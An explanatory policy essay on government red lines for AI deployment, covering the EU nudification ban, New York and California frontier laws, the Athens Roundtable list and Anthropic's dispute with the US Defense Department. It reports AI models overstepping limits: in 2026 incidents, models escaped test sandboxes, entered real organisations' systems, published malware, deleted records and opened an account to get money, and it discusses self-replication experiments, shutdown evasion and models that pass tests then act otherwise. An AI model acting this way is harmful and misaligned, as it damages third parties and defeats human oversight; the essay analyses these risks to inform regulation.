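# Government red lines for AI deployment: how to define them, enforce them and handle monopoly power

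## What a government red line for AI is

A government red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that a state announces in advance and prohibits anyone from crossing, without weighing costs and benefits case by case. The European Union's ban on "nudification" is a recent example. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may supply or use an AI system to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. When negotiators settled the text, the EU lawmaker Michael McNamara told the news agency AFP, "Today the EU has drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*).

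The ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It has different rules for the firm that supplies a system (the provider) and the person or organisation that uses it (the deployer). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out both sets of rules. A provider breaks the law by releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, or by releasing a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the material on purpose. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

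No clause lets a company defend a banned product by showing that it is popular or that film studios find it useful. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, makes exceptions for medical imaging, cartoonish drawings and criminal investigations. Legislators weighed the benefits and harms once, before anyone acted. The clause on general image generators is a less clear case of a red line, because a provider can comply by adding filters and lawyers can argue over what is "reasonable". It still qualifies, because releasing the generator without those safeguards is unlawful however much good the generator does.

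### Thresholds, licence conditions and promises

A company that reaches a red line has to stop. People often also use the term for a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability, shown in tests, at which some duty begins. A company that reaches one of these thresholds may go ahead once it has met that duty. Most capability thresholds come from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which the evaluation group METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In Anthropic's framework, a threshold marks when the company must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

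A licence condition is different again. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), contains something close to one. Under the version that the New York State Senate passed in 2026, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that files it and pays its share of the regulator's costs has met the condition, however dangerous its model is.

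Some red lines are promises made by companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to the UK government. The wording is as absolute as a statute's, but the companies set the thresholds and no court can enforce them. New York has since given company promises some legal force. Its attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. The state has still not decided where the line goes.

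### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and risks

Governments can draw a line around four different things.

A use red line limits what people may do with an AI system. Examples are the nudification ban on deployers and a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens on their conduct. A behaviour red line limits what the system itself may do, whoever is using it. For example, the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on the future of AI, says an AI agent must not spy through webcams even when spying would help with a legitimate request. Its candidate red lines also include bans on AI systems copying themselves without authorisation and breaking into computer systems. Russell and colleagues stress that listing a behaviour does not mean they want regulations to cover it.

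The two kinds of red line call for different enforcement. A state can punish a person after a forbidden use, but punishing a firm after its system has escaped control may come too late, so proponents of behaviour lines want developers to prove compliance before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, doubts that the developers of many current language models could supply such a proof. It would require those developers to redesign their systems, following the example of nuclear regulation, where an operator must show a very low probability of failure before starting a plant.

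A capability red line would forbid deploying any model that can do a certain thing. Anthropic's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government could use the same wording to ban the release of such a model.

A risk red line is defined by the probability and severity of harm. New York enacted one in the first version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by model conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The word "unreasonable"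 makes this an impure red line, because a developer could argue that the benefits made the risk reasonable.

The type of red line determines what an enforcer has to prove. In the case of biological weapons, a prosecutor enforcing a use line must show that someone tried to make one. Under a behaviour line, a tester needs only one conversation in which the model gave real help. A capability line requires a test of what the model could do with its safeguards off. A risk line requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is, which is the hardest of these to produce and the easiest to dispute, but it also covers dangers that nobody thought to list.

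### What counts as deployment

Deployment means making an AI system available for use. A company can offer a model to the public or to selected customers, run it only for its own staff (internal deployment), or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download (open-weight release). A ban on deployment covers only the kinds of deployment its drafters included.

Limited release is the simplest case to handle. Under both versions of New York's RAISE Act, giving even one outside customer access to a model counts as deployment, but giving access for testing does not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a similar exemption for developing or evaluating a model in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Without such an exemption, a ban could block the outside tests that would reveal whether a model crosses the line.

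The statutes differ more on internal deployment. The first New York text defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer that used a model internally could therefore have broken the ban. The 2026 text dropped the developer's own use from the definition and instead requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California similarly requires a developer to explain in its framework which safeguards it has, and why it thinks they are adequate, before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. Neither state forbids a company from using internally a model that is too dangerous to sell. This is a serious gap for behaviour lines, because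 a model can break into other computers from its developer's network as well as from a customer's.

The EU's wording is broader. Its nudification ban applies to "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use". Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The ban does not cover development, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) state that providers may keep building the technical ability to generate images.

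For open-weight models, a prohibition has to take effect before release, or it will constrain only the users. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded. The corrective steps the European Union expects of a provider when users get round the safeguards depend on how the provider distributed the system, with open-source release as the named example. This allowance is fair to providers, who cannot recall the files, but it may mean that the releases hardest to undo bring the lightest duties afterwards.

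### What a red line is for

The obvious purpose of a red line is deterrence, and the EU's ban on AI nudification apps is an early test of it. On 3 December 2026, a day after the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge whether the ban deters, but a fine deters only firms that expect to have to pay it. Regulators have also turned to the companies through which users find these tools. Officials asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

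A red line also gives firms notice, so they can design products to comply and investors can account for the limit when valuing companies. The recitals to the nudification ban list clarity for providers and deployers among its aims, alongside the protection of victims. The notice is incomplete so far because the Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

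Red lines also help companies coordinate, a less familiar purpose but perhaps a more important one for frontier models. The OECD.AI essay warns of a "race to the bottom" in which competition rewards speed over safety. Suppose two companies each have a risky model ready to release. Each assigns a value of 3 to both holding back, 2 to releasing alone, 1 to both releasing and 0 to holding back alone. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. Both companies would prefer to hold back together, but they may release anyway because they don't trust each other. A credible ban solves this by raising *p*, and the size of the fine hardly affects the result.

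If the value of releasing alone rises from 2 to 4, each company would most like to be the only seller. Releasing is then worth 1 + 3*p* and holding back is worth 3*p*, so releasing is better whatever the rival does. Reassurance no longer helps, and the expected penalty must be greater than 1 to deter release. Much of the disagreement over how strong enforcement must be is about which of these two situations the AI companies are in.

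Finally, publishing a red line commits the government to it, making it harder for officials to waive the limit for a company they favour or invent a new one for a company they dislike. The strength of that commitment depends partly on who else can enforce the limit. In the EU, individuals and organisations can go to court over breaches of the nudification ban. Both versions of New York's law rule out private lawsuits, which leaves enforcement to state officials.

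### From 2019 to December 2026

Outright product bans are much older than AI. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) point to the 1988 US ban on lawn darts, which followed only a few deaths. Their first AI example is from 2019, when Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called for a prohibition on systems that cannot comply with human rights law. UNESCO's later, non-binding recommendation on AI ethics rejected social scoring and mass surveillance. In Europe, some members of the European Commission's expert group on AI wanted red lines, but the group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed "critical concerns" instead. One of these was social scoring, which was on the AI Act's list of banned practices by 2024.

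That debate was about what people do with AI, but the Seoul summit of May 2024 moved attention to the models themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes how 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons. Sixteen companies also promised to publish their own thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. Follow-through was patchy, and METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the sixteen, without IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Two other companies, Magic and NVIDIA, bring the total to twelve frameworks, nine of which set conditions for halting a deployment. In September 2025 a coalition of scientists and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which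 urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

As of December 2026, red lines on uses of AI are established in law, especially in the EU. Red lines on AI behaviour of the kind Russell and colleagues list, such as a rule against self-replication, remain proposals, with partial exceptions in the EU and China. The EU's clause on general image generators depends on what a system reproducibly produces, and China requires providers of generative AI to show that their models will not produce certain prohibited content. On capability thresholds, California's and New York's statutes only require companies to define and publish their own.

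Risk lines have fared worst. New York's governor signed the ban on unreasonable risk on 19 December 2025, and it took effect under its own terms on the ninetieth day, about 19 March 2026. By that count, the ban lasted about eight days, until the governor signed its replacement on 27 March. The replacement contains no such ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

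## Choosing which deployments to prohibit

A ban takes a product away from everyone, including people who would have used it harmlessly. Proposals for red lines therefore try to reserve bans for the worst cases, usually by some mix of four tests: the harm is severe, nobody can undo it, people broadly agree that the act is unacceptable, and lesser measures such as filters, licences and fines would not control the harm.

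The first and last of these tests can be combined. Suppose a use of AI brings a yearly benefit *B* and, even with the best safeguards, has a yearly probability *r* of causing harm of size *H*. A ban that people obey does better than the safeguards whenever *rH* is larger than *B*. This explains why the US has banned some fairly minor dangers. Besides lawn darts, Randolph and Rotenberg mention the Food and Drug Administration's ban on powdered gloves. Neither product could cause a catastrophe, but people lost very little by giving them up. Nudification apps are a similar case. A general-purpose model has a very large *B*, so banning one is justified only if *H* is enormous or there is good evidence that safeguards fail.

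Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to learn. A government can try safeguards against a reversible harm and tighten them if they fail, but it can't do that once a pathogen is spreading. Broad agreement makes a ban easier to pass and to defend against lobbying, though it doesn't affect how dangerous a deployment is.

### Clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality

In a 2025 World Economic Forum article, Russell and colleagues say a red line should have three properties. Clarity means the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation is a severe harm and plainly against social norms. Universality means the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. They list nine candidate behaviours and concede that at least three do not fully meet these criteria.

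Clarity is the hardest property to satisfy, because one of the three items on the list is advice on weapons of mass destruction. Whether such advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge, so the same answer could be useless to one person and decisive for another. A drafter who applied the clarity test strictly would drop this item, even though it is one of the most dangerous on the list. It seems better to choose the red line on other grounds and then work on the wording.

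Obvious unacceptability is a better filter, but it often depends on how a ban is qualified. The article's ban on breaking into computer systems covers only unauthorised access, and its ban on physical attacks may exempt military uses that comply with the laws of war. People who agree on a general ban may still disagree about who can authorise what.

Defamation and discrimination fail the universality test because countries define them differently. This is a serious defect in an international red line but matters little in a domestic law. The EU, for example, did not need other countries to agree before it banned nudification.

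Russell and colleagues add that compliance should be hard enough to require more than a simple output filter. That makes sense if the aim is to improve safety engineering, but it is an odd way to choose what to ban, because a harm that firms can easily prevent is a good thing to prohibit.

### The Athens Roundtable

The broadest recent attempt to draw up a list took place in London on 4 December 2025, at the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO, worked in small groups. They first named risks that nobody should ever permit, then asked whether a prohibition would be politically feasible, measurable and clear. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussions from anonymised transcripts.

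The summary has seven areas of unacceptable risk:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The organisers numbered these areas but did not rank them, and they gave no vote counts. They warned that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus". The Future Society helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines and also selected the discussion groups. The result is therefore better evidence of what informed, mostly sympathetic people would choose as red lines than of agreement among governments or the public.

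Some participants wanted strict bans on children's access to powerful AI systems, while others thought broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression and leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. Participants also disagreed about evidence. Several argued that if regulators wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that industry asks for, they may never act on psychological harms that develop slowly and vary from person to person. On military AI, several participants favoured the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, but others feared that non-democratic states would stall the talks or weaken the result. Support was strongest for independent testing before deployment, which is a way to enforce red lines but doesn't determine where to draw them.

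### The main candidates

**Nuclear command.** Athens participants proposed an international prohibition on any AI system able to launch a nuclear weapon on its own. No other candidate ranks higher on severity and irreversibility. The main objection is that a state could easily comply formally without preserving real human judgement. An officer who has a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may approve it automatically, and participants expected that outsiders would always struggle to tell the difference. AI analysis could also shorten the time for a decision even if it had no connection to the launch system. A launch ban would still rule out the worst arrangement while sacrificing little, but it would need companion rules for warning and analysis.

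**Biological weapons.** The World Economic Forum article lists a ban on AI help with making biological weapons as a possible red line, and Athens participants discussed a strict prohibition. Agreement is unusually broad because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons. Several participants preferred extending existing treaties to negotiating new and possibly weaker ones. The Athens version would stop models from producing protein sequences or molecular structures that "could be used" to make a weapon, but vaccine researchers may need some of the same information. A narrower red line would cover only help that gives a malicious user a capability they would otherwise lack.

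**Mass surveillance.** UNESCO's recommendation rejects mass surveillance, and Athens participants would bar using AI to monitor or profile people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. The most likely offender is the state, which would also enforce the ban. Every government carries out some lawful surveillance, so drafters have to define when it becomes "mass". The Athens wording avoids this problem by specifying the purpose of the surveillance, but officials can easily deny a political purpose.

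**Impersonation of people.** Russell and colleagues list a possible red line requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human. This is probably the easiest candidate to write down and test, but it does poorly on severity. A booking assistant that fails to say it is an AI does little damage, and a disclosure rule with ordinary fines would probably be enough. The serious cases are mostly fraud, which is already a crime.

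**Self-replication and evasion of shutdown.** The list by Russell and colleagues also bans AI systems from copying themselves autonomously, though drafters would have to distinguish this from the routine copying that all software involves. The Athens participants counted both self-replication and resisting shutdown as unacceptable. The Universal Guidelines, an early set of AI principles cited by Randolph and Rotenberg, called for people to be obliged to terminate any system that is no longer under human control.

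The strongest objection to these two lines is that a violation may go undetected. A model can behave well in tests and pursue something else afterwards, so passing tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Athens participants suggested keeping advanced models away from the hardware that runs them, cloud computing services and large sums of money. They also recognised that a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade someone to give it access.

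**Superintelligence** is AI much more capable than the best humans in most or all domains. Athens participants worried that AI systems improving themselves could produce it faster than anyone could oversee, and discussed outright bans on models that update their own parameters in real time. Such a ban might not prevent superintelligence, because a company could reach it through a series of ordinary training runs. A ban on building superintelligence would be more direct but would need a threshold. Participants pointed out that AI already helps to train and improve AI, so any threshold on that continuous process would look arbitrary. They also thought a universal red line would require the US and China to coordinate. If both countries believe that the first to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, each has a reason to cheat.

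### Civil rights, catastrophe and the length of the list

Randolph and Rotenberg think protecting fundamental rights is a good place to start. Human rights law already contains prohibitions, and governments accepted the principle in a US-backed UN resolution, which called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". A government that starts with rights can also act on harms people are suffering now, without waiting for forecasts about future models.

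People who prioritize preventing catastrophe can reply that the victims of most rights violations can still go to court, while an engineered pandemic might leave no survivors to sue or no court to hear them. If political attention is limited, they would focus it on harms that later governments could not correct.

The two camps' concerns overlap more than you would expect from their lists. Mass surveillance violates rights, and it could also help a government stay in power indefinitely by crushing opposition, which would make the harm very hard to reverse. Emotion recognition in the workplace is intrusive, but a later government could end it with a new law. In terms of reversibility, mass surveillance is therefore closer to biological weapons than to most other civil rights issues.

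Legislators also have reason to keep the list short. The Athens summary contains 18 red lines across its seven areas. It lists a ban on hidden communication between AI systems three times, and it includes a right to challenge AI-influenced decisions, which is a safeguard rather than a prohibition. Each extra item brings its own exceptions and opponents. Once legislators have made exceptions to bans on defamation or discrimination, they may find it easier to make them for self-replication. Each added ban also leaves a regulator with a fixed staff less time for the others. But a long list attracts more allies, and Athens participants considered coalitions necessary for progress. Legislators can get some of the advantages of both by passing bans separately, as the EU did with nudification, so that a fight over one doesn't hold up the rest.

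### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold two red lines against the US government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

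It justified the surveillance limit by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It justified the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the consequences of a mistake. The weapons argument could stop applying as models improve, so it supports a temporary limit better than a permanent red line.

The department answered that military decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it is the government's best point, because a commander in combat can't wait for a supplier. Michael also objected that an Anthropic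 executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with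 the company, even if it was unrelated to defence.

The label rested on two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government under the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The law also required a finding that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and the government's record did not show that officials had considered any.

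On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The second law has a broader definition, which the majority read to cover any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic had no off switch for Claude, it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

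On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely.

The two sides agree on more than the litigation suggests. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises her decision but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They still disagree about whether the government may penalise a company beyond the loss of the contract.

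### Who should limit the government's own use

A supplier's contract is a weak way to set a red line. The supplier is unelected and can change its terms when it likes. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its limits technically. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so a refusal by one firm may only move the contract to another.

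Leaving the decision to the department has different weaknesses. An "all lawful uses" standard adds no limits beyond those already in law, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. Officials would also often be judging the legality of their own secret programmes.

Congress is better placed than the department or its suppliers to set these prohibitions. A statute would bind the department whichever model it bought, and no company would lose a contract for insisting on the prohibition. Judges could enforce a specific prohibition without having to second-guess military judgement as much. But Congress is slow, and governments tend to claim exemptions for national security, as the Athens participants predicted. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit beyond existing law. That is a reason to let companies refuse without further punishment, but not to give them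 a say over individual operations.

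## Writing a prohibition that can be tested

Most of the difficulty in enforcing a prohibition is in defining it. "AI systems must not hack" is easy to agree with but very hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to know whom it binds, which systems it covers, which act it forbids, under what conditions, at what threshold, what evidence proves a breach and what exceptions apply. Lisa Thee, who leads work on red lines for the Global Council for Responsible AI, argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) that regulators should borrow from computer security by defining the limit, testing for it and making companies prove that they comply.

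### The parts of a prohibition

A prohibition has to bind a person or an organisation, because a court can't fine a model. The drafter can choose the developer that trained the model, the company that supplies it, the customer who uses it or whoever is running it at the time, and these may be four different parties in a single incident.

The next step is to define which systems the prohibition covers. "All AI" includes spam filters, while "frontier models" excludes a small model trained specifically to break into computers. The choice matters less if the forbidden act is narrow, because a spam filter would not perform it anyway.

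A prohibition should name an act that an outsider can observe. Entering a computer leaves traces that inspectors can check, but they would disagree about what counts as "behaving maliciously". The prohibition should also state the conditions that separate the forbidden act from the same act done lawfully. A ban on hacking, for example, needs the phrase "without authorisation" because security firms routinely break into their clients' systems with their permission.

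The threshold sets how much of the prohibited act breaks the rule. A single real break-in is enough. For a test before release, the threshold has to be a rate, because a model that attempts a break-in in one run out of ten and a model that does so in one run out of 100,000 are both "capable" of it. The text also has to name the evidence that counts and require somebody to keep it, or the company under investigation will decide what the investigators see. Exceptions come last, and the drafter should define them as narrowly as the act.

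Here is a first attempt at a behaviour red line against unauthorised entry:

> A developer must not deploy a general-purpose AI system that knowingly enters a computer without its owner's authorisation. A single entry recorded in the system's logs is a breach. Entry for security testing is exempt if the owner has agreed to it in writing.

It has all seven parts, and a legislator could probably pass it. It would have failed in 2026.

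### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during security exercises and entered three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth case, from January. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

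In Anthropic's four cases, the models were doing a standard exercise in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. One model published malicious software that outside systems installed. Another downloaded a company's user data and deleted records.

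**Does testing count as deployment?** Anthropic ran these exercises as part of its routine checks before release. New York's law, like the first draft above, regulates deployment, and it does not count access given for testing as deployment. If the draft is read the same way, the developer of a model that entered strangers' computers has not broken the ban, because the tests were not a deployment.

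Yet a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The testers switch off the safeguards, give the model an attacker's task and leave it to work, in these cases for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. A ban on entering other people's computers should therefore apply to anyone who runs a system for any purpose, including testing. A ban on *releasing* a model that tends to enter them can keep the exemption for testing.

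The word "knowingly" transfers badly to AI models, as the Claude models show, although it seems fair and computer-crime laws written for people usually require intention or knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it eventually realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't.

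So Opus 4.7 had identified the computer as real but had not recognised that it lacked permission. The research model was wrong about both facts until it stopped. Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because what it wrote may not reliably indicate what it would have done with better information. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence and reran the model from points within the incident. Making the surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

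In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this in its later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Analysis of the model's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that its statements might differ from its internal state, and a defendant's lawyer could easily challenge such evidence. If the company that built the model, with full access to its internals, could get this wrong, a court is unlikely to do better.

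It seems better to define the offence without reference to the model's beliefs, though they still matter when choosing a fix. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions about permission would help with that model. They would probably help less with a model that explains away the evidence.

A ban that binds only "the developer" covers Anthropic but not the outside partner that built all four of its exercises. The partner may have been better placed to notice the open connection, which TechSpot attributes to a misunderstanding that involved Anthropic. Anthropic had trained the models, which ran without safeguards by design, and the prompts did not list which systems were in scope.

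The UK case differs because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The first draft would hold Anthropic to account for a test that a government body designed and ran. OpenAI's environment was isolated, but the models got out. In all three cases, somebody started the run and had the power to stop it, and a ban can most usefully bind that person.

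A second draft takes these points in:

> 1. Anyone who runs a general-purpose AI system, including for development or testing, must prevent it from entering any computer that they neither control nor have the owner's written permission to enter.
> 2. Any such entry is a breach, whatever the system concluded about its surroundings. If one party runs the system in an environment that another party built, both are liable.
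> 3. A developer must not release a system that attempts such an entry in the regulator's tests. The tests must be run with the safeguards that users will not be able to remove.
> 4. Anyone who runs such a system without safeguards against hacking must keep complete logs for two years and report any entry to the regulator within 72 hours.

Under this text, Anthropic and its partner are both in breach in all of Anthropic's cases. The OpenAI case is a breach if the models entered somebody else's systems after escaping, and the British institute is responsible for its own test. Clause 3 requires the regulator to test open-weight models without filters, because users can remove them from a model they have downloaded.

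This text could be criticized as harsh. OpenAI did isolate its models, and a firm that faces a heavy penalty for an honest accident may run fewer security tests or look less carefully for accidents. Changing "must prevent" to "must take reasonable steps to prevent" would soften the text, but every case would then involve an argument about what is reasonable. Another option is to keep the prohibition strict and reduce the penalty for firms that report promptly.

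Clause 4 is there because of how the incidents came to light. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a batch of records that contained the January incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further case as serious, and it has given METR wide access to check. Still, for months the only evidence of a break-in at a third party was in records that Anthropic held but hadn't yet searched.

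### Self-replication: one line, two verdicts

The second draft can be fairly short because "entering a computer without permission" already has a settled meaning. Self-replication has no settled meaning, and researchers who define it differently have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI has crossed the line.

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, to software that let each model plan and run commands on a computer, then instructed it to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a live and separate copy of the model running. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In 2025 the group tested 32 AI systems and reported that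 11 could replicate themselves, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

These results are real, but the models were told to copy themselves and had access to their own files and a machine to run on. Engineers do much the same copying whenever a service needs a second server. A statute saying that no AI system may "create a live and separate copy of itself" would ban this routine administration and treat it as equal to an escape.

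The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues (April 2025), breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: getting resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's parameters out of its developer's systems, running the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models could rent computers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication yet.

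That scoring favors the models. A model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.52. A real escape would also require every stage to work. If each of four independent stages has a 60% chance of success, all four will succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But a model that can retry a failed stage without being noticed will do much better.

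In its December 2025 trends report, the institute put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. Those figures are a year old and come from models well behind today's, so they are closer to a floor than an estimate of what current models can do. The 2026 incidents are also suggestive. In one, Mythos 5 looked for money and opened an account on its own, as an escaping model would need to do. But it did so to finish its exercise, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task.

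A usable definition of self-replication would focus on the danger that people lose the ability to switch the system off. For example, it could be defined as "causing a copy of itself to run on a computer that its operator does not control, without the operator's authorisation, so that the copy continues if the operator shuts the original down". The Fudan trials would not breach that wording, because the researchers controlled the machine and had asked for the copy. A drafter worried about waiting too long could set an earlier line at the component abilities, but should say so and not call it self-replication.

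### Compute and company size

A red line based on behaviour applies once a model has done something prohibited or tried to. Legislators also want a number they can use to identify earlier which models may be dangerous. The oldest candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵.

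Compute is a practical measure because a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts and an outsider can check it against the hardware. But it measures an input, not what the model can do. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years and will fall below California's threshold. In the Fudan follow-up, the models that copied themselves included some with 14 billion parameters. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixtieth of California's threshold.

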